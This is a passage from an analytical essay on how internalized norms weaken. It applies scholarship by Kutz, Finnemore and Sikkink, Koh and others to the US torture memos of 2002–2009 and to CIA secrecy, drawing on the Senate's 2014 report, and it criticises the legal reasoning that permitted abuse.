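# How internalized norms weaken under security pressure, from the torture memos to the INF Treaty and AI

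## What it means for a norm to be internalized, and how it can weaken

A norm is a shared standard of right conduct by which the members of a group judge one another's acts. Some norms are written into law, but many are not. People have internalized a norm when they follow it because they accept it or because it has become routine, so they normally do not consider the forbidden option. In the 1990s, scholars of international relations mostly studied how norms arise and spread. Later events led them to study how norms break down. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States tortured prisoners and began killing individual suspects with drones, though it had criticized other governments for both practices. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which Washington and Moscow had given up a whole class of missiles, ended in 2019. Several European countries have since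 left the treaty against landmines. Yet restraints on poison gas in the Second World War and on nuclear weapons since 1945 held under heavy pressure. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence, where companies and governments promise restraint while they race one another.

On 10 September 2001, the American ban on torture looked about as settled as a norm can be. The Convention against Torture, a 1984 United Nations treaty, forbids officials to inflict severe pain deliberately, or consent to others doing so, in order to extract information, punish, intimidate or coerce. The ban is non-derogable, meaning no emergency can suspend it. Schmidt and Sikkink (2019), in *Breaking the Ban?*, count the absence of exceptions as part of the norm's core. The United States ratified the treaty in 1994, and Congress made torture a federal crime. In 1999 the government told the UN committee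 that supervises the treaty that no exceptional circumstances could justify torture.

In *How Norms Die* (2014), the philosopher Christopher Kutz gives four reasons why soldiers and intelligence officers obeyed the ban on torture. They feared prosecution. The military trained its interrogators in the ban, and the interrogators took professional pride in getting answers without force. Lawyers and staff believed that American torture would endanger captured Americans. Kutz estimates that the norm had held for at least fifteen years, across several administrations.

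### How a norm takes hold

A norm differs from a mere regularity because people judge those who depart from it. Kutz points out that making eye contact in conversation and blinking every couple of seconds are both regular behaviours, but only eye contact is a norm. People think less of someone who avoids eye contact, but not of someone who blinks less often.

The standard account of how norms spread, Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), describes a life cycle in three stages. In the first, campaigners called norm entrepreneurs persuade an initial group of governments to adopt a norm. The second, a cascade, begins once roughly a third of states have adopted it, including those whose absence would defeat its purpose. Other governments then follow, often without pressure at home, because they want legitimacy, want to fit in, or want others to think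 well of them. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty countries, then spread to some forty-eight more in the next twenty years. In the third stage, internalization, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. This happens partly through habit and partly through professional training, which teaches soldiers, doctors and lawyers what to value as well as what to do. Norm carriers are the people and offices whose training and routines keep a norm in force. For the torture ban, they were mainly military lawyers and professional interrogators.

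In *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?* (1999), the American international lawyer Harold Koh describes how a country absorbs an international rule through a repeated cycle of interaction, interpretation and internalization. Someone, often a private group, confronts a government or an official in a court or another body that can declare the law. That body has to interpret the rule for the case at hand. The government then builds the interpretation into its statutes, standing procedures and legal advisers' offices, until following the rule is easier than breaking it. The ban on torture was internalized this way in the United States. In 1980, in *Filártiga v. Peña-Irala*, a federal appeals court let Paraguayan victims sue a Paraguayan official over torture, and other courts followed. Supporters of a Torture Victim Protection Act cited those rulings as precedents in Congress in the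 early 1990s, and the Act in turn helped persuade sceptical officials to ratify the Convention against Torture. Koh grades the outcome on a scale that runs from coincidence through conformity and compliance to obedience. Braking from 100 miles an hour to 60 at the sight of a police car is compliance, whereas a driver who obeys keeps to the limit even on an empty road.

### The missing stage

Internalization is the last stage of Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle. They acknowledged that many norms never reach the tipping point, and that new norms may arise to compete with an established one, but they did not describe how internalization could be reversed.

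In *Norm regress*, Ryder McKeown (2007) describes how an internalized norm can weaken, a process the paper calls norm regress. McKeown treats senior members of the Bush administration as norm revisionists, who broke the rule against torture and also presented torture, in both speech and policy, as a necessary tool in the war on terror. Americans came to regard torture as a normal and useful weapon, and the norm against it fell into a crisis of legitimacy inside the country that had been its most important advocate. McKeown warned that more torture by liberal states might spread the crisis to the international norm. On this account, officials can undo a norm by much the same means that campaigners use to establish it.

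Political scientist Charli Carpenter liked McKeown's idea but doubted the evidence for it. In a 2012 post on the blog Duck of Minerva, she objected that McKeown relied on the apathy of the American public, when the reactions of other states matter more for a norm among states. McKeown had also suggested that a norm is damaged most when an actor with moral authority violates it. Carpenter replied that the violator might lose its authority while the norm stayed as strong as before. Researchers can test both objections, and Schmidt and Sikkink later looked for the foreign reactions that Carpenter had found missing from McKeown's argument.

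Another repair, in *Norm internalisation revisited* (García Iommi 2019), changes the model's last stage by dropping the assumption that people comply with an internalized norm almost automatically. García Iommi describes such a norm as formally valid, socially recognized and culturally accepted by its audience, but still disputed. She adds regression as a fourth stage, which a norm enters when it becomes obsolete, changes or is replaced. This fits the torture ban better than the original model does, since most governments had signed up to the ban and many of them still tortured.

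Koh's theory met a similar challenge. He had argued that internalized rules are "sticky" because officials who have absorbed them resist orders to drop them. Another lawyer, Frederic Sourgens, argued that a sufficiently contemptuous president could pull apart the parts of the state that keep officials following the rules. In *International Law vs. Donald Trump*, a 2018 reply to critics, Koh called the worry serious but hoped it was premature, and added that lawyers had to make sure the rules held. This is a significant concession, because if a rule needs constant defenders, its internalization depends on people who can stop defending it.

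### Kutz's scale

Kutz offers the most useful description of how norms weaken, because he looks at how people think when they make a decision. At the top of his scale, a norm works as a filter, a term he takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. It keeps people from even considering some options. A hungry person walking past a fruit stall wonders whether to buy something now or wait until dinner, but does not consider stealing an apple. Similarly, an interrogator in 2000 with a silent prisoner thought about his next question and did not consider beating the man.

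At a lower level of internalization, the norm is a weighty reason. People now consider breaking it, and they weigh the wrongness of doing so against what they stand to gain, so they may or may not follow it. Kutz's example is a dinner guest whose host makes a racist remark, and who has to choose between the norm of politeness and the duty to object. The norm the guest breaks has still guided the decision. But Kutz insists that the wrongness itself must count for something. Someone who worries only about the penalty complies with the norm without being guided by it.

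Below that is weak presence. People mention the norm, or at least know that they are about to breach it, but they give it no weight in itself. The hungry man knows that he would be stealing, but thinks only about whether the shopkeeper is looking. At the lowest level, the norm is absent, and nobody notices that there was a rule to break.

A norm becomes easier to see as it weakens. Kutz recalls a remark by the philosopher Bernard Williams about a businessman who discusses having a competitor killed and then adds that it would be wrong. Williams thought that anyone who needs to say this does not hold the norm. Kutz would agree that something has already gone wrong when the killing is discussed, but he finds Williams's view too strict. A norm that failed to screen out the idea can still shape how someone looks back on the act and what he does next time.

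From the scale Kutz derives four signs of decay that an observer can look for in policy debate:

1. Options that were always physically possible, but that nobody used to raise, come up for discussion. Soon after the 2001 attacks American officials began to ask which painful methods would make prisoners talk.
2. People stop speaking in absolutes and start to weigh. "We do not torture" gives way to estimates of the lives that torture might save, a shift that Kutz blames on a "utilitarianism of fear".
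3. The norm and its enforcers figure in debate mainly as obstacles. Government lawyers wrote memos to shield interrogators from prosecution.
4. Even lip service disappears. Secretary of State Henry Stimson closed the American codebreaking office in 1929 because gentlemen do not read each other's mail, an objection that soon sounded quaint.

Kutz does not claim that every norm passes through all four signs, or in this order. His own Stimson story arguably stops before the last one, since he describes the later practice as one of not getting caught, which implies that people still expected someone to object. The torture ban never reached the last sign either, as officials continued to say publicly that the United States did not torture.

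### Arguments that strengthen a norm and arguments that wear it down

McKeown equated internalization with silence, and thought a public challenge weakens a norm even when its defenders win. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) disagree, and in *Things We Lost in the Fire* they distinguish two kinds of dispute. Applicatory contestation concerns whether or how a norm applies to a case, while everyone accepts the norm itself. Such disputes are normal, because no drafter can foresee every situation, and they tend to make the norm clearer. People today think gender equality requires far more than they did forty years ago, and this has not weakened the norm. Validity contestation concerns whether the norm should bind anyone at all. When it spreads, breaches become more common and other parties stop denouncing them.

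On this view, a breach alone does not necessarily weaken a norm. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue, for example, that American torture might even strengthen the ban on torture if other states condemn it, or if Washington defends it as a special exception to a rule it still accepts. But they fear the point at which people no longer call a violation a violation. They add that constant disputes about how to apply a norm also erode it, because nobody can then tell what it requires.

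Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues later tested the argument on six cases in the book *International Norm Disputes* (2023). The four recent cases were the torture ban, the duty to prosecute through the International Criminal Court, the moratorium on commercial whaling, and the "responsibility to protect" populations from atrocities. The two historical cases were privateering and the transatlantic slave trade. Norms tended to weaken when challengers attacked the validity of their core claims, and to stay robust when disputes were about how to apply them and did not become permanent. The sample is small, and the reasons for the attacks differed by period. In the recent cases, challengers turned against a norm because they thought international institutions treated them unfairly, while in the older ones the challengers' relative power mattered.

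The torture ban is hard to place in the distinction between disputes over a norm's application and disputes over its validity. Schmidt and Sikkink call the American conduct covert validity contestation, which means attacking the core of a norm in secret while publicly claiming to respect it. Some scholars instead read the American position as an argument about application, because it claimed an exception for captured terrorists. Schmidt and Sikkink's reading is more convincing, because the core of the ban is that it has no exceptions. The tone of a dispute is therefore a poor guide to its type, since officials who want to be rid of a norm have good reason to sound as if they are only clarifying it.

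### Why pressure is the test

Judging whether a norm has weakened requires some measure of its strength. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann proposed four dimensions of robustness, which Schmidt and Sikkink applied to the torture ban as it stood worldwide around 2000. Concordance, or belief in the norm's legitimacy, was high. More than 120 countries had ratified the Convention, and only seven of them had attached reservations that could seriously undermine it. Third-party reactions are how others respond to breaches and challenges, and governments had made few objections to those reservations. Compliance was poor, as many states went on torturing. Implementation, which means building a norm into laws and institutions, was also poor, since few bodies existed to stop states from torturing. Overall, Schmidt and Sikkink rated the ban "somewhat robust".

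None of these measures quite captures internalization. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that the most deeply internalized norms are hard to detect, because scholars find norms through the justifications people offer, and people don't justify behaviour that no one questions. Good behaviour also proves little by itself. Kutz imagines a man who would happily drink and drive but complies perfectly with the norm against it because his host has run out of alcohol.

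American officials faced some temptation to use torture before September 2001. The Clinton administration handed captives who might have valuable intelligence to allied governments that were willing to torture, and accepted diplomatic assurances that the allies would treat them with dignity. Kutz takes this as evidence that the ban had been internalized at home, since officials kept torture at a deniable distance. It is equally good evidence that they wanted the information torture might yield, and that the ban did more to stop Americans from torturing than to stop them from seeking the results. Kutz's first reason why the ban held is fear of prosecution, but by his own definitions fear makes people comply with a norm without being guided by it, and that compliance lasts only until somebody can promise immunity.

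A sceptic can go further and argue that the norm always contained an unspoken exception for very high stakes, so it did not decay in 2001 and the exception simply applied. Kutz grants that the historical record cannot settle this outright. He answers that the law stated the ban without exceptions, that military and FBI training stressed that it was absolute, and that officials who privately disagreed did not say so in public until after the attacks. This evidence gives his view some support, but an absolute norm and one with a silent exception look the same until the norm comes under pressure.

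Under pressure, norms erode by three main routes: reinterpretation, secret breach and open exit. Officials who reinterpret a norm keep the word and the public commitment but narrow what counts as a violation. Officials who breach it in secret avoid the argument and hide the act from norm carriers who might object. A government that exits openly gives notice under a treaty's withdrawal clause, which sets out the grounds on which a party may leave and how long it must wait. Other governments can respond to a public argument or an announced departure, but not to a programme they don't know about. Secrecy does leave the public standard in place, however, which is why Carpenter wondered whether activists are wise to press a government into openly defending what it would rather deny. Governments can also combine routes, as happened with reinterpretation and secrecy after 2001. Schmidt and Sikkink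 found that no state had withdrawn from the Convention against Torture or its two regional counterparts in Europe and the Americas.

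## The legal memos that permitted torture, 2002 to 2009

The Bush administration kept the United States in the Convention against Torture, but its lawyers reinterpreted the treaty and the American statute that enforces it, although neither text left much room for this. Article 2 of the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* allows no exceptions, even for war or the threat of war. The criminal statute, which Congress passed in 1994, covers torture outside the United States by people acting with official authority and carries up to twenty years in prison, or life imprisonment or death if the victim dies. The U.S. Department of State's *Consideration of reports submitted by States Parties under article 19* (2000), Washington's 1999 report to the UN committee, also stated that American law did not permit torture on a superior's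 orders. Less than three years later, the Justice Department told the White House that an interrogator charged with torture could plead necessity, self-defence or the president's war powers.

### Setting aside the Geneva Conventions

The lawyers dealt first with the Geneva Conventions of 1949. These protect prisoners of war from coercion, and Common Article 3, which appears in all four, forbids torture and cruel treatment of anyone detained in a conflict that is not between states. An American who violated Common Article 3 committed a federal crime under the War Crimes Act. In January 2002 a draft memo in the name of Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, recommended declaring that the conventions did not apply, partly to reduce the risk of prosecution under the act. Secretary of State Colin Powell objected that this would reverse more than a century of American policy and weaken the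 protection of American troops.

On 7 February 2002, President Bush determined in *Humane Treatment of al Qaeda and Taliban Detainees* that no part of the Geneva Conventions applied to al Qaeda, since it was not a state and had not joined them. He accepted that the conventions applied to the war with the Taliban, but classed Taliban fighters as unlawful combatants without the rights of prisoners of war. He also denied both groups the protection of Common Article 3, which covers conflicts that are not international, because he considered these conflicts international in scope. This left al Qaeda prisoners outside both the rules for wars between states and the rules for other wars.

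Bush still directed the armed forces to treat detainees humanely and to follow the principles of Geneva "to the extent appropriate and consistent with military necessity". He presented this as policy, which a president can change, and did not address it to the CIA. The torture statute was the main legal barrier left for the CIA.

### The August 2002 memo

In late March 2002 American and Pakistani forces captured Abu Zubaydah, whom the CIA took for one of al Qaeda's most senior leaders. The agency wanted to use harsher methods on him and asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch, what the federal torture statute allowed. John Yoo, one of the office's deputies, did most of the drafting with a junior colleague, and Jay Bybee, its head, signed the opinion on 1 August. The opinion, *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§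 2340-2340A* (2002), is usually called the Bybee memo. It narrowed the meaning of torture, argued that the president could order what still counted as torture, and offered defences for anyone charged anyway.

The statute defines torture as an act "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering" on a person in custody, but it does not define "severe". Dictionary definitions suggested pain that is hard to endure. In a comment on an early draft, Yoo asked his colleague whether the word appeared elsewhere in federal law, and she found it in statutes on health benefits. Those statutes define a medical emergency by symptoms, such as severe pain, that could lead a sensible layperson to expect that a patient risks serious harm to health, bodily functions or an organ without prompt care. The lawyers concluded from this that physical pain amounts to torture only if it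 matches the pain of serious injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death".

This was a poor inference. In the health statutes, severe pain is a warning sign of possible damage, and Congress was not defining how much pain counts as severe. The lawyers also added death, which does not appear in the statutory passage they quoted.

For mental pain the statute is stricter. It requires "prolonged mental harm" arising from one of four causes:

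- inflicting or threatening severe physical pain;
- using or threatening to use drugs or other procedures meant to disrupt the senses or personality profoundly;
- threatening imminent death;
- threatening to do any of these things to someone else.

The lawyers read "prolonged" to mean harm lasting months or even years, such as post-traumatic stress disorder.

Yoo and Bybee then turned to intent. Criminal law distinguishes general intent, where a person knows what he is doing, from specific intent, where he acts to bring about the forbidden result. The Supreme Court illustrated the difference with a man who robs a bank at gunpoint and waits for the police because he wants treatment for alcoholism in prison. He knowingly takes the money by force, but he lacks the specific intent to keep it. Yoo and Bybee reasoned that an interrogator who knows he will cause severe pain likewise lacks specific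 intent if the pain is not his objective. They added that an honest belief that he was not causing such pain would clear him, even if the belief was unreasonable. They conceded that a jury would probably infer intent from knowledge. An interrogator who uses pain to get answers does intend the pain, as a means, but an official looking for reassurance could easily have concluded that wanting only the information was a defence.

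The claim about presidential power went much further. The lawyers argued that questioning captured enemies is part of waging war, and that the president has complete discretion over how to wage it. Congress could therefore no more regulate interrogations than it could direct troop movements. If the statute applied to interrogations the president had ordered, they argued, it would be unconstitutional and the Justice Department could not enforce it. Yoo and Bybee did not discuss *Youngstown* (1952), the leading case on the limits of presidential power in wartime, in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. They also did not address Congress's constitutional power to make rules for the armed forces and for captures. If they were right, the meaning of "severe" hardly mattered, because a president could order any act.

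The lawyers turned last to the defences. Necessity, or the "choice of evils", excuses a crime that prevents a greater harm, and they wrote that any harm to a prisoner "would pale to insignificance" beside an attack that might kill thousands. The obvious objection is that an article of the Convention rules out exceptions. The lawyers replied in a footnote that Congress knew of the article when it wrote the statute and omitted it, which in their view left the defence open.

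Yoo and Bybee set aside the Convention against Torture's ban on exceptions when it stood in the way of a defence, but ten pages earlier they had relied on that ban to narrow the definition of torture. Israel's Supreme Court had ruled in 1999 on methods such as violent shaking and painful seating, and had said that interrogators might in some cases plead necessity. Yoo and Bybee reasoned that, since the Convention bars that plea for torture, the Israeli judges must have thought the methods fell short of torture.

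Self-defence was harder to apply, because a shackled prisoner is not attacking anyone. The lawyers drew on the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who had argued in 1989 that a terrorist who helped set a plot in motion is to blame for the danger and may be hurt if nothing else will stop the plot. They added that an interrogator could invoke the nation's right to defend itself.

Yoo addressed the treaty in a separate letter from the Office of Legal Counsel (2002), dated the same day. When the United States ratified the Convention, it attached an "understanding" that defined torture in nearly the words Congress later used in the statute. Yoo concluded that American duties under the treaty were identical to those under the statute. That may be a fair argument about the definition of torture, but the understanding does not mention emergencies, so it could not cancel the article barring exceptions.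 He also offered the practical reassurance that no international court could review American conduct under the treaty and that the UN committee had no power to enforce it.

### The techniques for Abu Zubaydah

In a second, classified memo, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (2002), Bybee applied this reasoning to one man and approved ten techniques the CIA had proposed. Some sounded mild, such as grasping a prisoner's collar or holding his face. Others let interrogators slam him against a flexible false wall, shut him in a dark box for up to eighteen hours, put an insect in the box with him, or keep him awake for up to eleven days. In waterboarding, they would strap him to a sloping bench, cover his nose and mouth with a cloth and pour water on it for 20 to 40 seconds at a time, so that his body reacted as if he were drowning.

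Bybee found that none of the techniques caused severe pain. The waterboard, he wrote, inflicted "no pain or actual harm whatsoever". He also concluded that it could not cause severe suffering, because he read "pain and suffering" as a single concept and each episode was short. The other August memo has an appendix of cases in which American courts had found torture. In one, guards put a towel over a shackled prisoner's nose and mouth and poured water down his nostrils. The prisoner had also endured other abuse, including death threats and years of near-solitary confinement, so the case does not settle whether waterboarding alone is torture. But it was the closest precedent in the lawyers' own files, and Bybee's analysis of physical pain did not mention it.

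The evidence on mental harm came from a military course called SERE (survival, evasion, resistance and escape), in which instructors use such methods on American personnel to prepare them for capture. Of 26,829 Air Force students trained between 1992 and 2001, only 0.14 percent left the course for psychological reasons. But the students knew they were in a course and that it would end. The Justice Department's ethics unit, the Office of Professional Responsibility, later cited an instruction in a SERE manual to back off before a student developed "learned helplessness". The CIA wanted Abu Zubaydah to believe that cooperation was the only way he could influence what happened to him.

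Bybee limited his approval to the facts the CIA had supplied, including its assurance that interrogators would not repeat the techniques much, but they waterboarded Abu Zubaydah at least 83 times in August 2002.

### Why the CIA wanted an opinion

CIA staff feared prosecution. John Rizzo, the agency's acting general counsel, told the Office of Professional Responsibility that he thought the techniques were lawful but that some came "close to the line at a minimum". According to John Bellinger, the legal adviser to the National Security Council, the agency first wanted prosecutors to promise in advance not to bring charges. Michael Chertoff, who headed the criminal division, flatly refused.

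A legal opinion was the next best protection, because the Justice Department can hardly prosecute officials for acts it has told them in writing are lawful. Jack Goldsmith, who took over the Office of Legal Counsel in 2003, later wrote that its opinions can work as "an advance pardon", and compared them to get-out-of-jail-free cards. The drafting history of the Bybee memo fits this account. The draft of 12 July 2002 had four parts, all about what torture meant. The final version, finished less than three weeks later, added two more, on the president's war powers and on criminal defences. Those parts would be far more useful to an official who expected an indictment than to one convinced that his methods were not torture.

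On one reading, the ban on torture still had force. If the government had cared nothing for it, it would not have spent four months building a secret legal case, and officials would not have insisted on calling the methods something else. The CIA took the threat of punishment seriously enough to seek protection before it began the programme in earnest. On the other reading, the ban had become an obstacle for lawyers to overcome, which is the third of Kutz's signs of decay. Bellinger thought Yoo was under "pretty significant pressure" to find an answer that would justify the programme. In emails, Yoo and his colleague called their work the "bad things opinion". When they weighed torture against the lives it might save, they treated it as a smaller harm and gave no weight to its being wrong in itself.

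The first reading fits officials like Chertoff, whose refusal left the threat of prosecution in place. The second fits the people who planned the programme, because they were worried about the penalty. They were also careful about whom they told. Attorney General John Ashcroft restricted knowledge of the project to a handful of people in his department, and Yoo recalled Bellinger telling him to keep it from the State Department, which had written the 1999 report to the UN.

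### Objections from the FBI and the military

Some officials refused to take part in harsh interrogations before the lawyers had finished their memos. Two FBI agents reached Abu Zubaydah's secret prison ahead of the CIA's interrogators and questioned him by building rapport. He identified a photograph of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed as the planner of the September 11 attacks. The CIA team then took over, convinced that he was holding back and that only harsher methods would work. An FBI agent described what they did as "borderline torture". FBI headquarters ordered the two agents not to take part, and both had left by early June 2002, two months before Bybee signed the torture memos. For the FBI, the ban still worked much like Kutz's filter. But withdrawing the agents also removed the people there who were most likely to object.

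The military's lawyers had more effect. In December 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved stress positions, hooding, forced nudity and the use of prisoners' fear of dogs for interrogations at Guantánamo Bay. Naval investigators told Alberto Mora, the Navy's general counsel, that interrogators there were abusing a prisoner. Mora protested twice to William Haynes, the Pentagon's general counsel, without result. On 15 January 2003 he handed Haynes a draft memo that described the methods as cruel and unusual treatment at best and torture at worst, and said he would sign it that afternoon. Rumsfeld suspended the techniques the same day. A signed memo would have put a senior lawyer's warning on record, so officials could not later have claimed ignorance.

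Rumsfeld then set up a working group to review interrogation methods, and Yoo provided its legal analysis. In a memo of 14 March 2003, he applied most of the August memo's reasoning to the armed forces. He added that ordinary criminal laws, such as those against assault and maiming, did not apply to military interrogations of enemy combatants abroad. The Office of Legal Counsel also argued that a death threat followed by lasting trauma was not enough for a conviction unless prosecutors proved that the interrogator had meant to cause lasting trauma.

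The senior uniformed lawyers of all four services objected in writing. Major General Jack Rives of the Air Force warned that several of the proposed techniques violated criminal and military law on their face and could expose interrogators to prosecution. But the working group had to treat Yoo's opinion as controlling, and its leaders finished the final report in April without showing it to Mora. The objectors won a partial victory that month, when Rumsfeld approved a new list of techniques that left out the harshest ones.

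### Withdrawal and replacement

Goldsmith became head of the Office of Legal Counsel in October 2003. He was a conservative who shared many of the administration's views on terrorism, but he thought the interrogation opinions were badly reasoned and far broader than necessary. In December he told the Pentagon to stop relying on Yoo's March memo. Someone leaked the Bybee memo to the press in June 2004, weeks after photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq appeared. Goldsmith withdrew it that month and resigned. Gonzales told reporters that the memo's discussion of presidential power had been irrelevant and unnecessary to anything the president had done.

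Daniel Levin, the acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel, issued a public replacement, *Definition of Torture Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A*, on 30 December 2004. He called torture abhorrent to American law and values, rejected the comparison with organ failure and death, and recognized severe physical suffering as separate from severe pain. He left out the claim about presidential power, reasoning that the president had forbidden torture anyway. But he stated in a footnote that the office's earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees would be the same under the new standards, and the government gave up none of its techniques.

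The classified memo on techniques remained in effect until May 2005, when Steven Bradbury, Levin's successor, replaced it with two others. He concluded in one that the CIA's techniques were lawful when interrogators used them individually, and in the other that they were lawful in combination. A third memo that month dealt with Article 16 of the Convention, which covers cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment that falls short of torture. Bradbury concluded that the article did not apply to the CIA's prisons abroad, and that the techniques would comply with it even if it did.

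These later memos matter more to norm decay than the notorious Bybee memo of 2002, because they kept the permission in place with more careful arguments after exposure had discredited the earlier ones. The Bybee memo was so extreme that even Attorney General Michael Mukasey, a Bush appointee, called it a "slovenly mistake", yet he judged Bradbury's analysis "correct and sound".

### Repairing the law

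In late 2005 Congress banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody anywhere. Senator John McCain, whom North Vietnamese captors had tortured, sponsored the ban, and the Senate passed it by 90 votes to 9. The ban became part of the Detainee Treatment Act, which also confined military interrogators to the methods in the Army Field Manual. But the Act did not hold the CIA to the manual, and it gave officials a legal defence if they had relied in good faith on a lawyer's advice. The CIA already had Bradbury's opinion that its methods were not cruel. When Bush signed the Act, he said he would interpret it consistently with his powers as commander in chief.

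The Supreme Court further weakened the memos' legal basis in June 2006, when it held in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that Common Article 3 covered the conflict with al Qaeda. The ruling overturned a central part of Bush's 2002 decision and revived the threat of war-crimes charges. The administration went back to Congress, which passed the Military Commissions Act that October. The act narrowed the War Crimes Act to a list of grave breaches and made the change retroactive. In July 2007, Bradbury wrote one more memo, approving six techniques under the new rules. They included sleep deprivation of up to four days but no longer included waterboarding.

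On 22 January 2009, two days after taking office, President Obama ordered every agency to follow the Army Field Manual in interrogations and told the CIA to close its detention sites. He also barred officials from relying on any Justice Department interpretation of interrogation law issued between 11 September 2001 and the end of Bush's term. A later president could revoke the order, so in 2015 McCain and Senator Dianne Feinstein won a 78 to 21 vote to put the limit into law. A future administration would then need Congress to authorize methods outside the manual. The statute also prevents much of the old legal argument, because an interrogator can check a technique against a list instead of deciding how much pain is severe.

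### Misconduct findings and the lack of prosecutions

The Office of Professional Responsibility spent nearly five years investigating the memos. Most of Yoo's emails were gone, and several former officials refused to talk. In July 2009 the investigators concluded that Yoo had committed intentional professional misconduct and that Bybee had acted in reckless disregard of his duty to give thorough, objective and candid advice. They planned to refer both men to the state authorities that discipline lawyers.

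The decision fell to David Margolis, a senior career official who had handled such appeals since the 1990s. Margolis (2010), in *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct*, rejected the findings and blocked the referral. Under the unit's own rules, misconduct meant violating a known and unambiguous obligation, and he was not persuaded that the investigators had identified one. He noted that they had left those rules out of their first two drafts. They had also changed their reasoning about the health-benefit statutes. They first argued that a lawyer could not borrow a phrase from an unrelated law, but in the final report they accepted the practice and objected only that these particular laws did not help explain severe pain. Margolis nevertheless found that Yoo and Bybee had shown poor judgment by overstating how certain their conclusions were,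 and he said his decision did not endorse their work.

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defended the two lawyers in 2004, writing that a legal adviser should analyse the law and leave morality and policy to others. That is reasonable, but it does not excuse omitting *Youngstown* from the legal analysis. Mukasey and his deputy complained that the investigators had ignored how little time the lawyers had in the frightening months after the attacks, but Yoo told the investigators that he had felt no time pressure until near the end.

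Courts convicted some of the people who abused prisoners, including low-ranking soldiers from Abu Ghraib and a CIA contractor who beat an Afghan detainee who later died. No American prosecutor charged anyone for designing the CIA programme, approving it or writing its legal opinions. Bybee had become a federal appeals judge before his memo leaked, and Yoo returned to teaching law at Berkeley. When Obama released four of the classified memos in April 2009, he said that CIA interrogators who had used waterboarding would not face prosecution (PBS News Hour, *Memos Shed New Light on CIA Interrogation Tactics*, 2009). His attorney general, Eric Holder, extended this assurance to anyone who had acted in good faith within the Office of Legal Counsel's guidance. A special prosecutor looked into cases that might have gone beyond that guidance, and in 2012 Holder closed the last two, both deaths in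 custody, without charges. The government had repudiated the opinions by then, but they had given the CIA the protection from prosecution that Chertoff had refused in 2002.

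## Secrecy in the CIA detention programme and the Soviet germ weapons programme

The Justice Department approved the CIA's interrogation methods on the basis of facts that only the CIA could supply and hardly anyone outside the agency could check. The Soviet Union hid a much larger breach for much longer. It helped write the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then built a vast germ weapons programme using apparently civilian institutes as cover. Secrecy can help officials break a norm by keeping likely objectors away, shielding legal arguments from criticism, protecting officials from disgrace, and leaving outsiders with nothing definite to respond to. The two governments relied on these effects to different degrees.

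### The Senate's evidence on the CIA

The fullest account of the CIA programme is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). The committee's staff read more than six million pages of cables, emails and other CIA records and wrote a report of over 6,700 pages. The committee published a summary of about 500 pages. The staff used interviews that the CIA's inspector general and oral historians had already conducted. They did not interview CIA officials because the Justice Department was running a criminal investigation and the agency would not make its employees appear.

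The Senate inquiry grew out of the CIA's destruction of interrogation videotapes. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the intelligence committee, described the events in a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation* (2014). In 2005, shortly after CIA lawyers raised the concern that Congress might find out about the tapes, CIA personnel destroyed recordings of the interrogations of Abu Zubaydah and another prisoner, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. Senators learned of the destruction from the *New York Times* two years later. Their staff then read the cables describing the same sessions and found far more brutal treatment than the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, had described. The committee voted 14 to 1 for a full review, but the Republicans soon withdrew from it, and the final vote to approve the study was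 9 to 6.

In findings that Reuters reproduced in *U.S. Senate report on CIA practices*, the committee concluded that the CIA had detained at least 119 people and used the harsh techniques on at least 39 of them. The agency had told Congress and the public that it detained fewer than 100 people and used the techniques on less than a third of them. At least 26 of the 119 did not meet the standard President Bush had set for secret detention in September 2001, which required that a detainee pose a continuing, serious threat to Americans. The CIA held one man with an intellectual disability only to pressure a relative. It held two others because a prisoner under harsh interrogation had invented a link between them and al Qaeda.

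Secrecy also kept the CIA's own leaders ignorant. At a prison code-named COBALT, guards kept prisoners shackled in total darkness with a bucket for a toilet. The agency had put a junior officer with no relevant experience in charge of the site. In November 2002, guards left a prisoner named Gul Rahman half naked and chained to a concrete floor, and he died there, apparently of hypothermia. When the inspector general questioned the agency's leaders the next year, they knew little or nothing about the site, and some believed nobody used the harsh techniques there.

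### Keeping objectors away

On White House instructions, the CIA did not brief Colin Powell or Donald Rumsfeld on the details of the interrogations until September 2003. Powell had opposed setting aside the Geneva Conventions, and an internal CIA email from that July recorded the White House's worry that he would "blow his stack" if he were told. CIA officers told American ambassadors not to discuss the programme with the State Department, and in two countries they asked local officials not to tell the ambassador about talks on a new prison.

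The agency was equally secretive with its overseers. It first briefed the leaders of the Senate committee in September 2002, after interrogators had already used the techniques. When the chairman, Bob Graham, asked for more information, CIA staff noted internally that he would soon leave the committee, and did not answer. Other members heard nothing until September 2006, by which time 117 of the 119 prisoners had entered CIA custody. The inspector general learned of the programme only after Rahman's death. The CIA also avoided holding Abu Zubaydah on an American military base, partly because it would have had to declare him to the Red Cross.

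According to CIA records, no officer briefed President Bush on the specific techniques before April 2006. Bush wrote in his 2010 memoir that he had looked at the proposed list and approved most of it, so the records may not settle what he knew.

Some of the people who knew about the programme objected. Interrogators opposed using the techniques on prisoners who they thought had nothing more to tell, and medical staff questioned whether the methods were safe. Headquarters regularly overruled them, and supervisors sometimes told officers not to put their concerns in writing. A spoken complaint inside a secret programme lacks the leverage Alberto Mora had when he stopped Rumsfeld's techniques at Guantánamo by threatening to sign a memo.

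### Legal advice on false facts

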